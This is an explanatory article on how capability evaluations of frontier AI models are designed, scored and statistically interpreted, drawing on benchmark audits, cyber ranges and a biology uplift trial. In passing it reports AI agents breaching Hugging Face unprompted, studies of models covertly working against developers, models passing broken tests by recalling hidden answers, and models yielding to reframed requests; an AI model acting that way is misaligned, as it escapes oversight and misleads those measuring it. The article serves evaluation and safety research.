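# Capability Evaluations for Frontier AI Models: What They Measure, How They Are Built, and What Small Samples Can Show

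## What is a capability evaluation, and what can its result show?

A capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do a particular thing, such as prove a theorem, write working software or break into a computer network. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these networks on vast amounts of text. When a developer connects a model to software tools, it can also search the web, run commands and edit files, and is then called an AI agent. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

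Some evaluations track general ability, much as school exams do. Others look for abilities that could cause serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or in making chemical or biological weapons. These are preferably run before the model's public release. Both kinds use the same methods.

### The parts of a test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find flaws in computer programs. She picks a short program that reads image files and has one known error. If a file misstates its own size, the program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside and crashes. She gives the model the source code and asks for a file that triggers the crash. This is a task, which consists of one problem and its instructions, environment (here, a sealed-off computer with the program on it) and scoring rule.

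The model only produces text on its own, so the evaluator adds a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the output and keeps a record of earlier steps. The scaffold repeats this loop until the model submits a file or uses up its allowance of text. One attempt, from instructions to submission, is called a run. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can differ, and one may fail where the other succeeds. A grader then judges the submission. For the image reader, the grader can be a few lines of code that open the submitted file and check for the crash. An essay or a laboratory plan may need a human expert or another model to grade it.

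The evaluator wants to make a claim about a task family, such as all memory errors in programs roughly the size of the image reader, so she builds forty tasks to represent it. If she runs each task five times and 90 of the 200 runs succeed, she can report a score of 45%. The model could have solved eighteen of the programs every time and the other twenty-two never, or it could have solved each of the forty in two or three runs out of five. The second pattern is more useful to an attacker who can try again, because repeated attempts can solve all forty programs instead of only eighteen.

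The score also depends on how the model is tested. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that invited proposals for better tests in early 2025, uses the word "evaluation" for the whole measurement process, including the test conditions, tasks, grading and reporting. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that different people can run on different models. Two teams can run the same benchmark on the same model with different scaffolds and allowances, and publish different scores even though neither made a mistake.

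### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Whether the model can find the flaw is a question of capability. The blog post *evals narrow and wide* (lyadalachanchu, 2025) defines capability as what a model can do under ideal prompting, with clear instructions, plenty of context and the tools it needs. Propensity is how likely the model is to do the thing unprompted. To test propensity, the evaluator could ask the model to tidy up the program's documentation, leave the flaw within reach, and watch whether the model exploits it to open files it should not read.

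The difference became practical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents went out of control and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives the breach as the background to OpenAI's later agreements with outside evaluators. A capability test can show in advance that agents have the skill for such a breach, but it shows little about whether they will use that skill when nobody has asked them to.

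Most evaluators study both properties by giving the model inputs and examining its outputs. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes in its textbook that the vast majority of current evaluations use such behavioural techniques, but suggests that propensities may need more work on the model's internals, because the aim is to understand the tendencies behind the behaviour. A single observation also shows less about a propensity than about a capability. One uninvited break-in shows that the propensity is above zero, but it does not give the rate, which is what matters for a model with millions of users.

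To test safeguards, by contrast, testers try to get past a developer's protections against misuse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that monitor the conversation and block dangerous output. A model may be able to find the flaw, and willing to do so for anyone who asks, while a filter stops the answer from reaching the user. The result of a safeguard test can therefore change as soon as the developer alters a filter, even if the model is as capable as before.

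One recent benchmark, DualChem, measures both ability and safeguards. Scale AI built it with a United States government centre, and it consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they answered correctly about half the time, with the best at roughly 67%. These accuracy figures measure ability but not safeguards. On safeguards, Scale found that models which recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. Its researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

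The two can also distort each other. If a model declines to look for the flaw, a careless grader records a failure, and the score then understates what the model could do for someone who gets around the refusal. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore prefer to test a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, if the developer will supply one. Refusal rates are also an uncertain measure of how well safeguards work. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model can answer properly at first and give in after the user has reframed the request several times.

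### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

If the model produces a file that crashes the image reader, it can find that flaw with that scaffold and token budget. A failure is much less conclusive, because the model may lack the skill, or the evaluator may have written unclear instructions, left out a tool, cut the run short or built a grader that rejects a correct answer.

The asymmetry between success and failure is logical. A model can do a task if at least one workable set-up leads to success, where a set-up is any combination of prompt, scaffold, tools and allowance that someone might use. One good run establishes that. Showing that the model cannot do the task would require showing that every workable set-up fails, and the evaluator has tried perhaps three or four. She has not fully ruled out even those, since runs differ and a set-up that failed five times might succeed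 on the sixth.

CeSIA warns that minor changes in prompt format can cause large variations in measured performance. It also lists other influences that evaluators may overlook, including the exact model version, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and the computers on which the test runs. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the literature on safety evaluations, concludes that benchmarks often fail to establish true upper bounds on ability or to predict behaviour in deployment. A developer needs such an upper bound to claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

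People who argue that a model lacks an ability assume, without saying so, that the evaluators tried about as hard as anyone will after release. But a small team with a few weeks is at a disadvantage against a very large number of users with no deadline. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance, and how far it can close this gap is a large subject.

A success also has to be genuine. If a description of the image reader's flaw was on the web when the developer gathered its training text, the model may have recalled the answer, in which case the run is no evidence that it can find new flaws. The model may have crashed the program by some irrelevant route that the grader failed to exclude. On a multiple-choice test, it may have guessed correctly. An evaluator can usually check for these problems by reading the record of the run, which is far easier than searching the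 rest of *S*.

A model that does well on a test task may still be unable to cause the harm people fear. Open Philanthropy asked for tests that can "rule in" serious risks as well as rule them out, meaning that a strong performance would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Many existing tests are too easy for that. According to Open Philanthropy, Cybench, a set of computer-security exercises, measures a precursor of the most dangerous hacking skills but does not directly test whether a model can discover the rare and valuable flaws that a program's makers do not know about. Easy tests are still useful when models fail them. If a model fails at the elementary steps after a serious effort to help it succeed, there is some reason to think it would fail at the whole task. Once models pass, a harder test is needed to show whether the danger is real.

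The same logic applies to tests of propensity, where some of the most important claims now under examination are negative and therefore hard to prove. In November 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, agreed to assess whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the claims Apollo will examine, including that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong evaluations do not elicit it and that models have not attempted it during internal use. One clear counter-example would refute any of these claims, but no number of uneventful runs would prove that the models have no such tendency.

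### The sampling problem

Every evaluation is thus a sample, and usually a small one. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual review by the research group Arb Research, says capability evaluations aim to provide tools that can "actually check" whether a model has a certain capability or propensity, but concedes that the field defaults to "low-n sampling of a vast latent space". This is a judgement based on wide reading, with no measurement to support it, and the reviewers say that they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. Even so, the arithmetic of almost any test supports their judgement.

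Here *n* is the number of observations. In the reviewers' sentence, "latent space" means everything a model might do in response to any instructions, tools or situations it could meet. Most of this behavior is latent in the ordinary sense that nobody sees it until a prompt brings it out. Machine-learning researchers, however, normally use the phrase for the space of internal vectors, the lists of numbers by which a network represents its inputs.

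Suppose the flaw-finding tasks vary across ten programming languages, thirty types of flaw, five program sizes and four levels of hint in the instructions. That makes 6,000 combinations. The evaluator's forty tasks can sample at most forty of them, or about 0.7%, and each combination stands for an unlimited number of actual programs. In a conversation, each further turn also multiplies the number of paths the exchange can take.

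A model's ability varies across the space of possible tasks, so its results on a few of them may not hold for the rest. lyadalachanchu calls this space "too large and uneven" for any one suite of tests, and proposes dividing the work between narrow evaluations, which each check one well-specified skill, and wide evaluations, which set open-ended tasks that require flexible reasoning. This division helps organise the work, but it does not show how well a result on forty tasks predicts performance on untested ones.

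### Who runs evaluations, and why the results matter

Developers do most of the testing themselves, before and after release, and have the fullest access to their own models. Among the specialised outside organisations, METR, a non-profit, is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, and Transluce and Goodfire build tools for examining models' behaviour and internal workings. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that all four would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

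How independent this makes them is disputed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, technical infeasibility or intellectual property, and chooses which of its staff Apollo may interview. The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face breach gives an idea of the working conditions. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had a total of six days on site. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

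Governments have their own evaluators. The United Kingdom and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British one, now the AI Security Institute, has often tested models before release, but its access depends on the developers. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not receive new models from either company. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. The latest name follows an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*).

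The American centre is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and states that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The centre still issues guidance through its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments in late November on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives its user. An earlier NIST call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, states that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

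Companies already base decisions on these unsettled practices. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and several developers have promised specific precautions, such as tighter security or a pause in training, if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Open Philanthropy calls such promises "if-then commitments" and notes that they depend on accurate evaluations, because a test that misses the ability won't trigger the precaution. In September 2026, leading American developers also made voluntary pledges to the White House on internal evaluations and external audits.

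Release decisions are also coming to depend less on tests of what a model can do. While models failed at dangerous tasks, a developer could defend a release by pointing to the failures. Once a model succeeds, the developer has to argue from what the model tends to do and whether the safeguards hold. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the control of untrustworthy AI systems, expects deployment decisions to rely more on alignment audits, which test whether models act as their developers intend. Its analysis expresses uncertainty about whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model a year or so later.

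## How is a test built, from a feared harm to a score?

Designers of dangerous-capability tests usually start from a feared harm and work towards tasks that a model can attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this approach to build The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

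### From a harm to its hardest step

"Cyberattack" is too vague a harm to test. A designer has to decide who the attacker is, what he has at the start and what he wants. In The Last Ones, the attacker already has a way into a small company's network and wants to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. Success on this test is therefore not evidence that a model could break in from outside.

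Most harms take several stages, and people find some stages much harder than others. Suppose an attack has five stages, and an unaided attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of four stages but only a 5% chance at the other. If the stages are independent, the attacker completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. A model that made success certain at one of the easy stages would raise that figure to just under 4%, while one that raised the chance of success at the hard stage to 50% would raise it to about 33%. Designers call the hard stage the bottleneck, and they want tasks that require completing it.

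Finding the bottleneck takes evidence about real attacks. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of past incidents, to build a "basket" of representative attack chains. They then searched the chains for bottleneck stages that AI could automate or simplify. Records of past attempts and incidents show what attackers tried with the models they had. The basket also covers methods the researchers anticipate, and for those they have to rely on judgement.

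AISI judged that the hard part of a cyberattack is joining the steps together. It had previously relied on capture-the-flag challenges, short exercises in which a model breaks into a small system and retrieves a hidden string of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that even the expert-level challenges test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines and can take experts days or weeks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that the public challenges AISI had adapted were unrealistic and limited in complexity, and that they represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began to build its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges.

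### Environment and grader

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes The Last Ones as one long task, with 32 steps grouped into nine milestones on the way to the database. The network runs on virtual machines. The model works through a simple scaffold with standard security tools and may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When the record of its work grows too long, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. The model learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no signal of partial progress.

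The simulation omits obstacles that a real attacker would face. Nobody defends the network, much of the usual defensive software is missing, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that a model that succeeds can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access. It says it cannot tell whether such a model would get through good defences, and it is now building ranges with active monitoring and incident response.

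The score is the share of the attack's 32 steps that the model completes. No model had finished the whole attack before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026, so a grader that counted only complete attacks would have given every earlier model zero and hidden the differences between them. With step scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22.

An average like this can mislead on its own. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten runs, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed. In the other seven runs it averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6. The average also gives every step the same weight, although some are surely harder than others, so a model that completes 16 steps is not necessarily halfway to the data. AISI also reports the number of complete attacks, and the two figures are much more informative together.

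Other answers take more judgement to score. For each medical conversation in the benchmark HealthBench, physicians wrote a list of criteria that add points for good conduct and deduct them for bad. A second language model decides which criteria an answer meets, so its grading mistakes affect the score.

### Human comparison and the passing level

A score of 22 steps means little to a reader who does not know how hard the steps are for people. Evaluators therefore try to establish a human baseline, which is a measure of how well people do on the same tasks. The baseline also helps evaluators check the test, because a task that several competent people cannot solve may be faulty.

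Baselines are expensive, so evaluators often use estimates instead, such as the 20 hours for The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on just over a third of its suite of shorter cyber tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. The evidence is thinnest for long tasks, because only six in the suite take eight hours or more and AISI has few human timings for them. Other experts might also have been faster or slower than those AISI timed. METR's measure of task length depends on human timings too.

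A cheaper method is to grade tasks by the experience they normally require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades cyber tasks this way, from apprentice level (less than a year of experience) to expert level (typically ten years or more). Neither human completion time nor required experience reliably ranks tasks by their difficulty for a model, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

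The designer must also set a passing level, including how often a model has to succeed. AISI's measure of task length requires success in 80% of runs. That is a sensible standard for a tool people rely on, but an attacker can try again, and a model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success in five. The designer should choose the level before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to set it just above the tested model's score.

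### Four designs compared

Evaluators can put most of these steps into practice in four ways, which differ greatly in cost and realism.

Question sets take the least compute to run. A model answers each question in one attempt and a program or another model marks the answer, so a test can include hundreds of questions. Published evaluations on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, typically allow up to about 64,000 tokens per question, while one run of The Last Ones is allowed about 1,500 times as many. The weakness of question sets is that people almost never cause harm by answering exam questions.

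Short agent tasks require a model to act, for example by repairing a program or capturing a flag. AISI's suite has 71 such cyber tasks, according to McFadyen and colleagues. They list a spending cap of $2 in the original paper on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, and $60 in an AISI study of cyber challenges, compared with about $80 for The Last Ones, a long simulation. Running a long simulation is therefore not much more expensive than running a short task on a generous budget. Building one is probably the larger obstacle, since AISI had only two of these simulated networks, called ranges, in May 2026. Ten runs on one range also measure only how reliably a model defeats that network, so they are not equivalent to a sample of ten networks.

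The most realistic design tests how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, then compare the two groups' results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a biology laboratory.

| Design | Typical sample | Cost of one attempt | Main gap from reality |
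|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Hundreds of questions | Thousands of tokens, up to a million for hard mathematics | No action in the world |
| Short agent tasks | Dozens to hundreds of tasks | Up to tens of millions of tokens | Skills tested in isolation |
| Long simulated environment | One or two environments, five to ten runs each | Up to 100 million tokens | No active defenders |
| Controlled trial | 153 people in Hong and colleagues' trial | About 150 laboratory hours per person | Supplies and equipment already in place |

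### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help beginners with the practical work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the experiments, but everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models.

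The participants worked on five tasks, three of which formed the core of the process. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily have arisen by chance.

The trial could have missed a real effect, so its main result rules out very little. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

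The rest of the data showed signs of a modest benefit. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The 95% interval, a range of plausible values, ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a mild reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because successes were so rare, which makes it weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered.

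The trial needs a comparison group to show whether the language model helped. More than two-thirds of beginners with a model kept cells alive, but so did more than half of those using ordinary web pages and videos. Without the second result, a reader might attribute the first group's success to the model. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial also shows how hard it is to fix a passing level in advance. Few people could pass a preliminary exercise, so on the second day the researchers added an easier standard for it. After the study, they lowered the threshold for producing virus because the original did not suit the conditions of the experiment. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either one.

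These modest results contrast with scores on question sets. AISI reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting in chemistry and biology. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write such questions in technical language that a beginner would not know to use, and that a beginner often can't recognise a wrong answer. In their trial, the models frequently gave incorrect genetic sequences and reagents. The participants may also have used the models badly. 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis, but people who used the models more did no better on the cell task.

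These findings do not give an upper limit for current models. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also supplied the equipment and materials and never required participants to complete one project from start to finish, so the success rates do not show how many beginners could do the whole job alone.

### Construct validity

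The gap between laboratory and question set is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A benchmark translates an abstract ability into a set of tasks and then into a scoring rule, and either step can make the score a poor measure of the ability. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of school mathematics problems that its makers use to study reasoning. A model could score badly because it reads poorly or makes arithmetic mistakes, or score well because it has seen the problems before.

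For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to examine how designers handle these links. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Slightly more than half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and about a third compared models with people. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

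How designers choose items can distort a score even when each item is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics problems from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on these problems would not predict how well a model handles large numbers, and nobody could tell this from the score alone.

Their review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published without peer review, which include many of the tests of dangerous capabilities. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that were reviewed twice. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that weaknesses are common.

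AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, shows the same problem in a cyber test. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in the first round of tests because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure showed very little about the model's ability to attack industrial systems. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

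Researchers can check construct validity by testing whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability and predict performance outside the test. Reading the failed attempts takes less work and often reveals more. If models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability, as on Cooling Tower, the designer needs to change the task or the claim.

### What audits found

A designer can choose the right ability to test and still write faulty tasks. Three audits in 2026 found widespread faults in benchmarks that developers had been using to track progress.

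SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports or feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model receives the written report and the code as it stood at the time, and must write a fix. The grader then runs hidden tests, which mostly come from the project's own fix. Three human engineers reviewed each task in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

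Most of the faults were in the grader. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests passed only repairs written in a particular way. One test, for example, required a function name that the report never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not requested in the report.

The faulty tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. The slow progress that OpenAI had noticed over the previous six months was therefore partly due to how few sound tasks remained unsolved. This is likely to happen to any benchmark as models improve, because broken tasks make up a growing share of those left unsolved.

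OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later it audited that benchmark too and withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision identified 200 faulty tasks, and software engineers conducting a parallel review identified 249. Some faults had the opposite effect from those in the older benchmark, because the tests checked too little and let incomplete repairs pass.

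The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Honest work should score no higher than about 76%, because between 23% and 25% of the tasks are broken, even without counting those whose main fault was a lax test. Models must be passing some tasks with incomplete or misleading instructions by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests require. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test for its models' failures, but outside engineers reviewed the tasks independently, and passing tasks by guesswork or memory does not reflect well on the models.

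Stored answers can be wrong even in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and another program checks it. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The proportion was higher after human review, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the corrected edition of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. When the stored answer is wrong, the grader rejects correct answers, so scores on the old edition are hard to compare with scores on the new one.

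### Contamination

Some models also pass because their training text contained the test problems or their solutions. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen unintentionally because many benchmarks are on the web.

OpenAI's suspicions grew when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required an option that the problem description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the option from the project's release notes.

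OpenAI then used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The questioning model had the task and its solution, and for up to 15 turns it tried different ways to make the other model recite them. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their repairs, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. Because the questioning model might give the answer away, another model checked the worst cases for such leaks. The experiment establishes that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many percentage points of their scores come from memory. OpenAI also reports evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen.

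Contamination can occur even if a model never saw the exact test items, because it may have learned closely related material. Bean and colleagues also point out that developers who repeatedly try to improve on a popular benchmark will end up with methods that suit that benchmark in particular. When other researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, models did markedly worse on them than on the originals.

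Benchmark designers can put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. They can also generate fresh problems for each round or keep the problems private. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of the rest. The solution to a custom range such as The Last Ones is also less likely to be in training data than the solution to a public capture-the-flag challenge, as long as it stays off the web.

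When test problems are kept private, outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. But publishing the problems does not guarantee that anyone will check. SWE-bench Verified had been public for eighteen months before OpenAI published its audit, and throughout that time developers quoted scores on it when they released new models.

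## How uncertain is a score from a few tasks and a few runs?

Even when every task is sound and the grader makes no mistakes, a score depends partly on luck. A different set of forty tasks might have been easier, and a second run of each task might have gone differently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first effect data noise and the second prediction noise. Running each task more times reduces only prediction noise, while adding tasks reduces both.

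### Tasks and runs

For a given model and set-up, each task has a true success rate, the share of runs that would succeed if the evaluator could repeat the task forever. These rates differ from task to task. Their variance, the average squared distance from their mean, is the between-task variance, B. Single runs also scatter around the rate of their own task. If that rate is p, the variance of one pass-or-fail run is p(1 − p), which comes to 0.25 for a coin flip and to zero for a task that the model always or never solves. The average of this quantity over all tasks is the within-task variance, W. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two for a mean score over n tasks with K runs each:

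variance of the score = B/n + W/(nK)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the model's true average over the family. In a large test, the score falls within about two standard errors of that true average 95% of the time.

Suppose a model scores 50% on forty tasks. Very different patterns of true success rates across the tasks could produce that score, and the standard error depends on the pattern.

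| True success rates | One run per task | Ten runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks always solved, half never | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 7.9 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Every task a coin flip | 7.9 | 2.5 | 0 |

If the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, W is zero and extra runs don't reduce the standard error. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task, B is zero and ten runs per task cut the standard error from about 8 points to 2.5. Miller shows that when success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a second run of each task removes a third of the variance, and more runs can remove at most two-thirds. One run per task can't distinguish these three patterns, because B and W add up to 0.25 whenever the average is 50%. An evaluator has to repeat at least some tasks to learn which pattern applies.

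Tests of agents often come close to the all-or-nothing pattern. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten repeats per task. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. Repeats on such a test mainly confirm the first result. An evaluator who can do 400 runs would do better to run 400 different tasks once each, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points whatever the pattern. But building that many tasks may not be feasible, so evaluators often repeat the ones they have.

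Some evaluators try to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Miller advises against this. At zero temperature, the model always gets a true-or-false question right if it used to do so 70% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to get it right 30% of the time. On a test where these success rates were evenly spread, extra runs could have brought the standard error down towards 4.6 points, but at zero temperature it stays at 7.9. The evaluator is also testing the model at a setting that its users may not choose.

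Data noise does not matter if nobody wants to generalise beyond the tasks in the test. Wang's examples are a driving exam with published questions and a famous unsolved problem. Nor does data noise matter to an evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can defeat one particular simulated network.

### Three successes out of ten, and six

In AISI's tests, the older checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six, so the newer one looks twice as reliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

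Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a checkpoint's true success rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of cases if evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times. The Wilson interval, which works well for small counts, runs from about 11% to 60% for the older checkpoint and from 31% to 83% for the newer one. A true rate of 45% is well within both intervals.

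Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so testing the difference itself is better. If the checkpoints were equally good, their nine successes in twenty attempts would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time by chance. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gives a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint is better. These figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but the counts are also quite compatible with no improvement and give very little information about its size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need roughly forty attempts with each checkpoint.

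Other results are stronger evidence of improvement, including the newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower. Epoch AI reports that the earlier version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but that the April version is much better at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

### Small tests and zero successes

The interval most people learn first is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve. With only ten results, this approximation can be poor. For one success in ten, the formula gives an interval from −9% to 29%, which includes impossible negative scores. For no successes, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the model can never succeed.

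In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 test results with between 3 and 100 questions each. They set the true success rates themselves and counted how often each kind of uncertainty interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal formula contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones performed well at every size, and the researchers recommend both.

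The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian intervals because the researchers drew the true rates from the uniform distribution that those intervals assume. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal formula.

When a model fails every run, an evaluator can calculate an upper bound on its success rate. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. This falls to 5% when p is about 26%, so the upper bound after ten failures is about 26% at 95% confidence. For larger tests, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs, or about 1% after 300 failures.

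A bound of 26% offers little reassurance about a dangerous task. At that rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. The 1% bound requires 300 independent observations. Suppose the evaluator instead ran thirty tasks ten times each, and the model either always or never solves a given task. The evaluator would then have only thirty useful observations, and the model could still solve nearly 10% of the tasks in the family.

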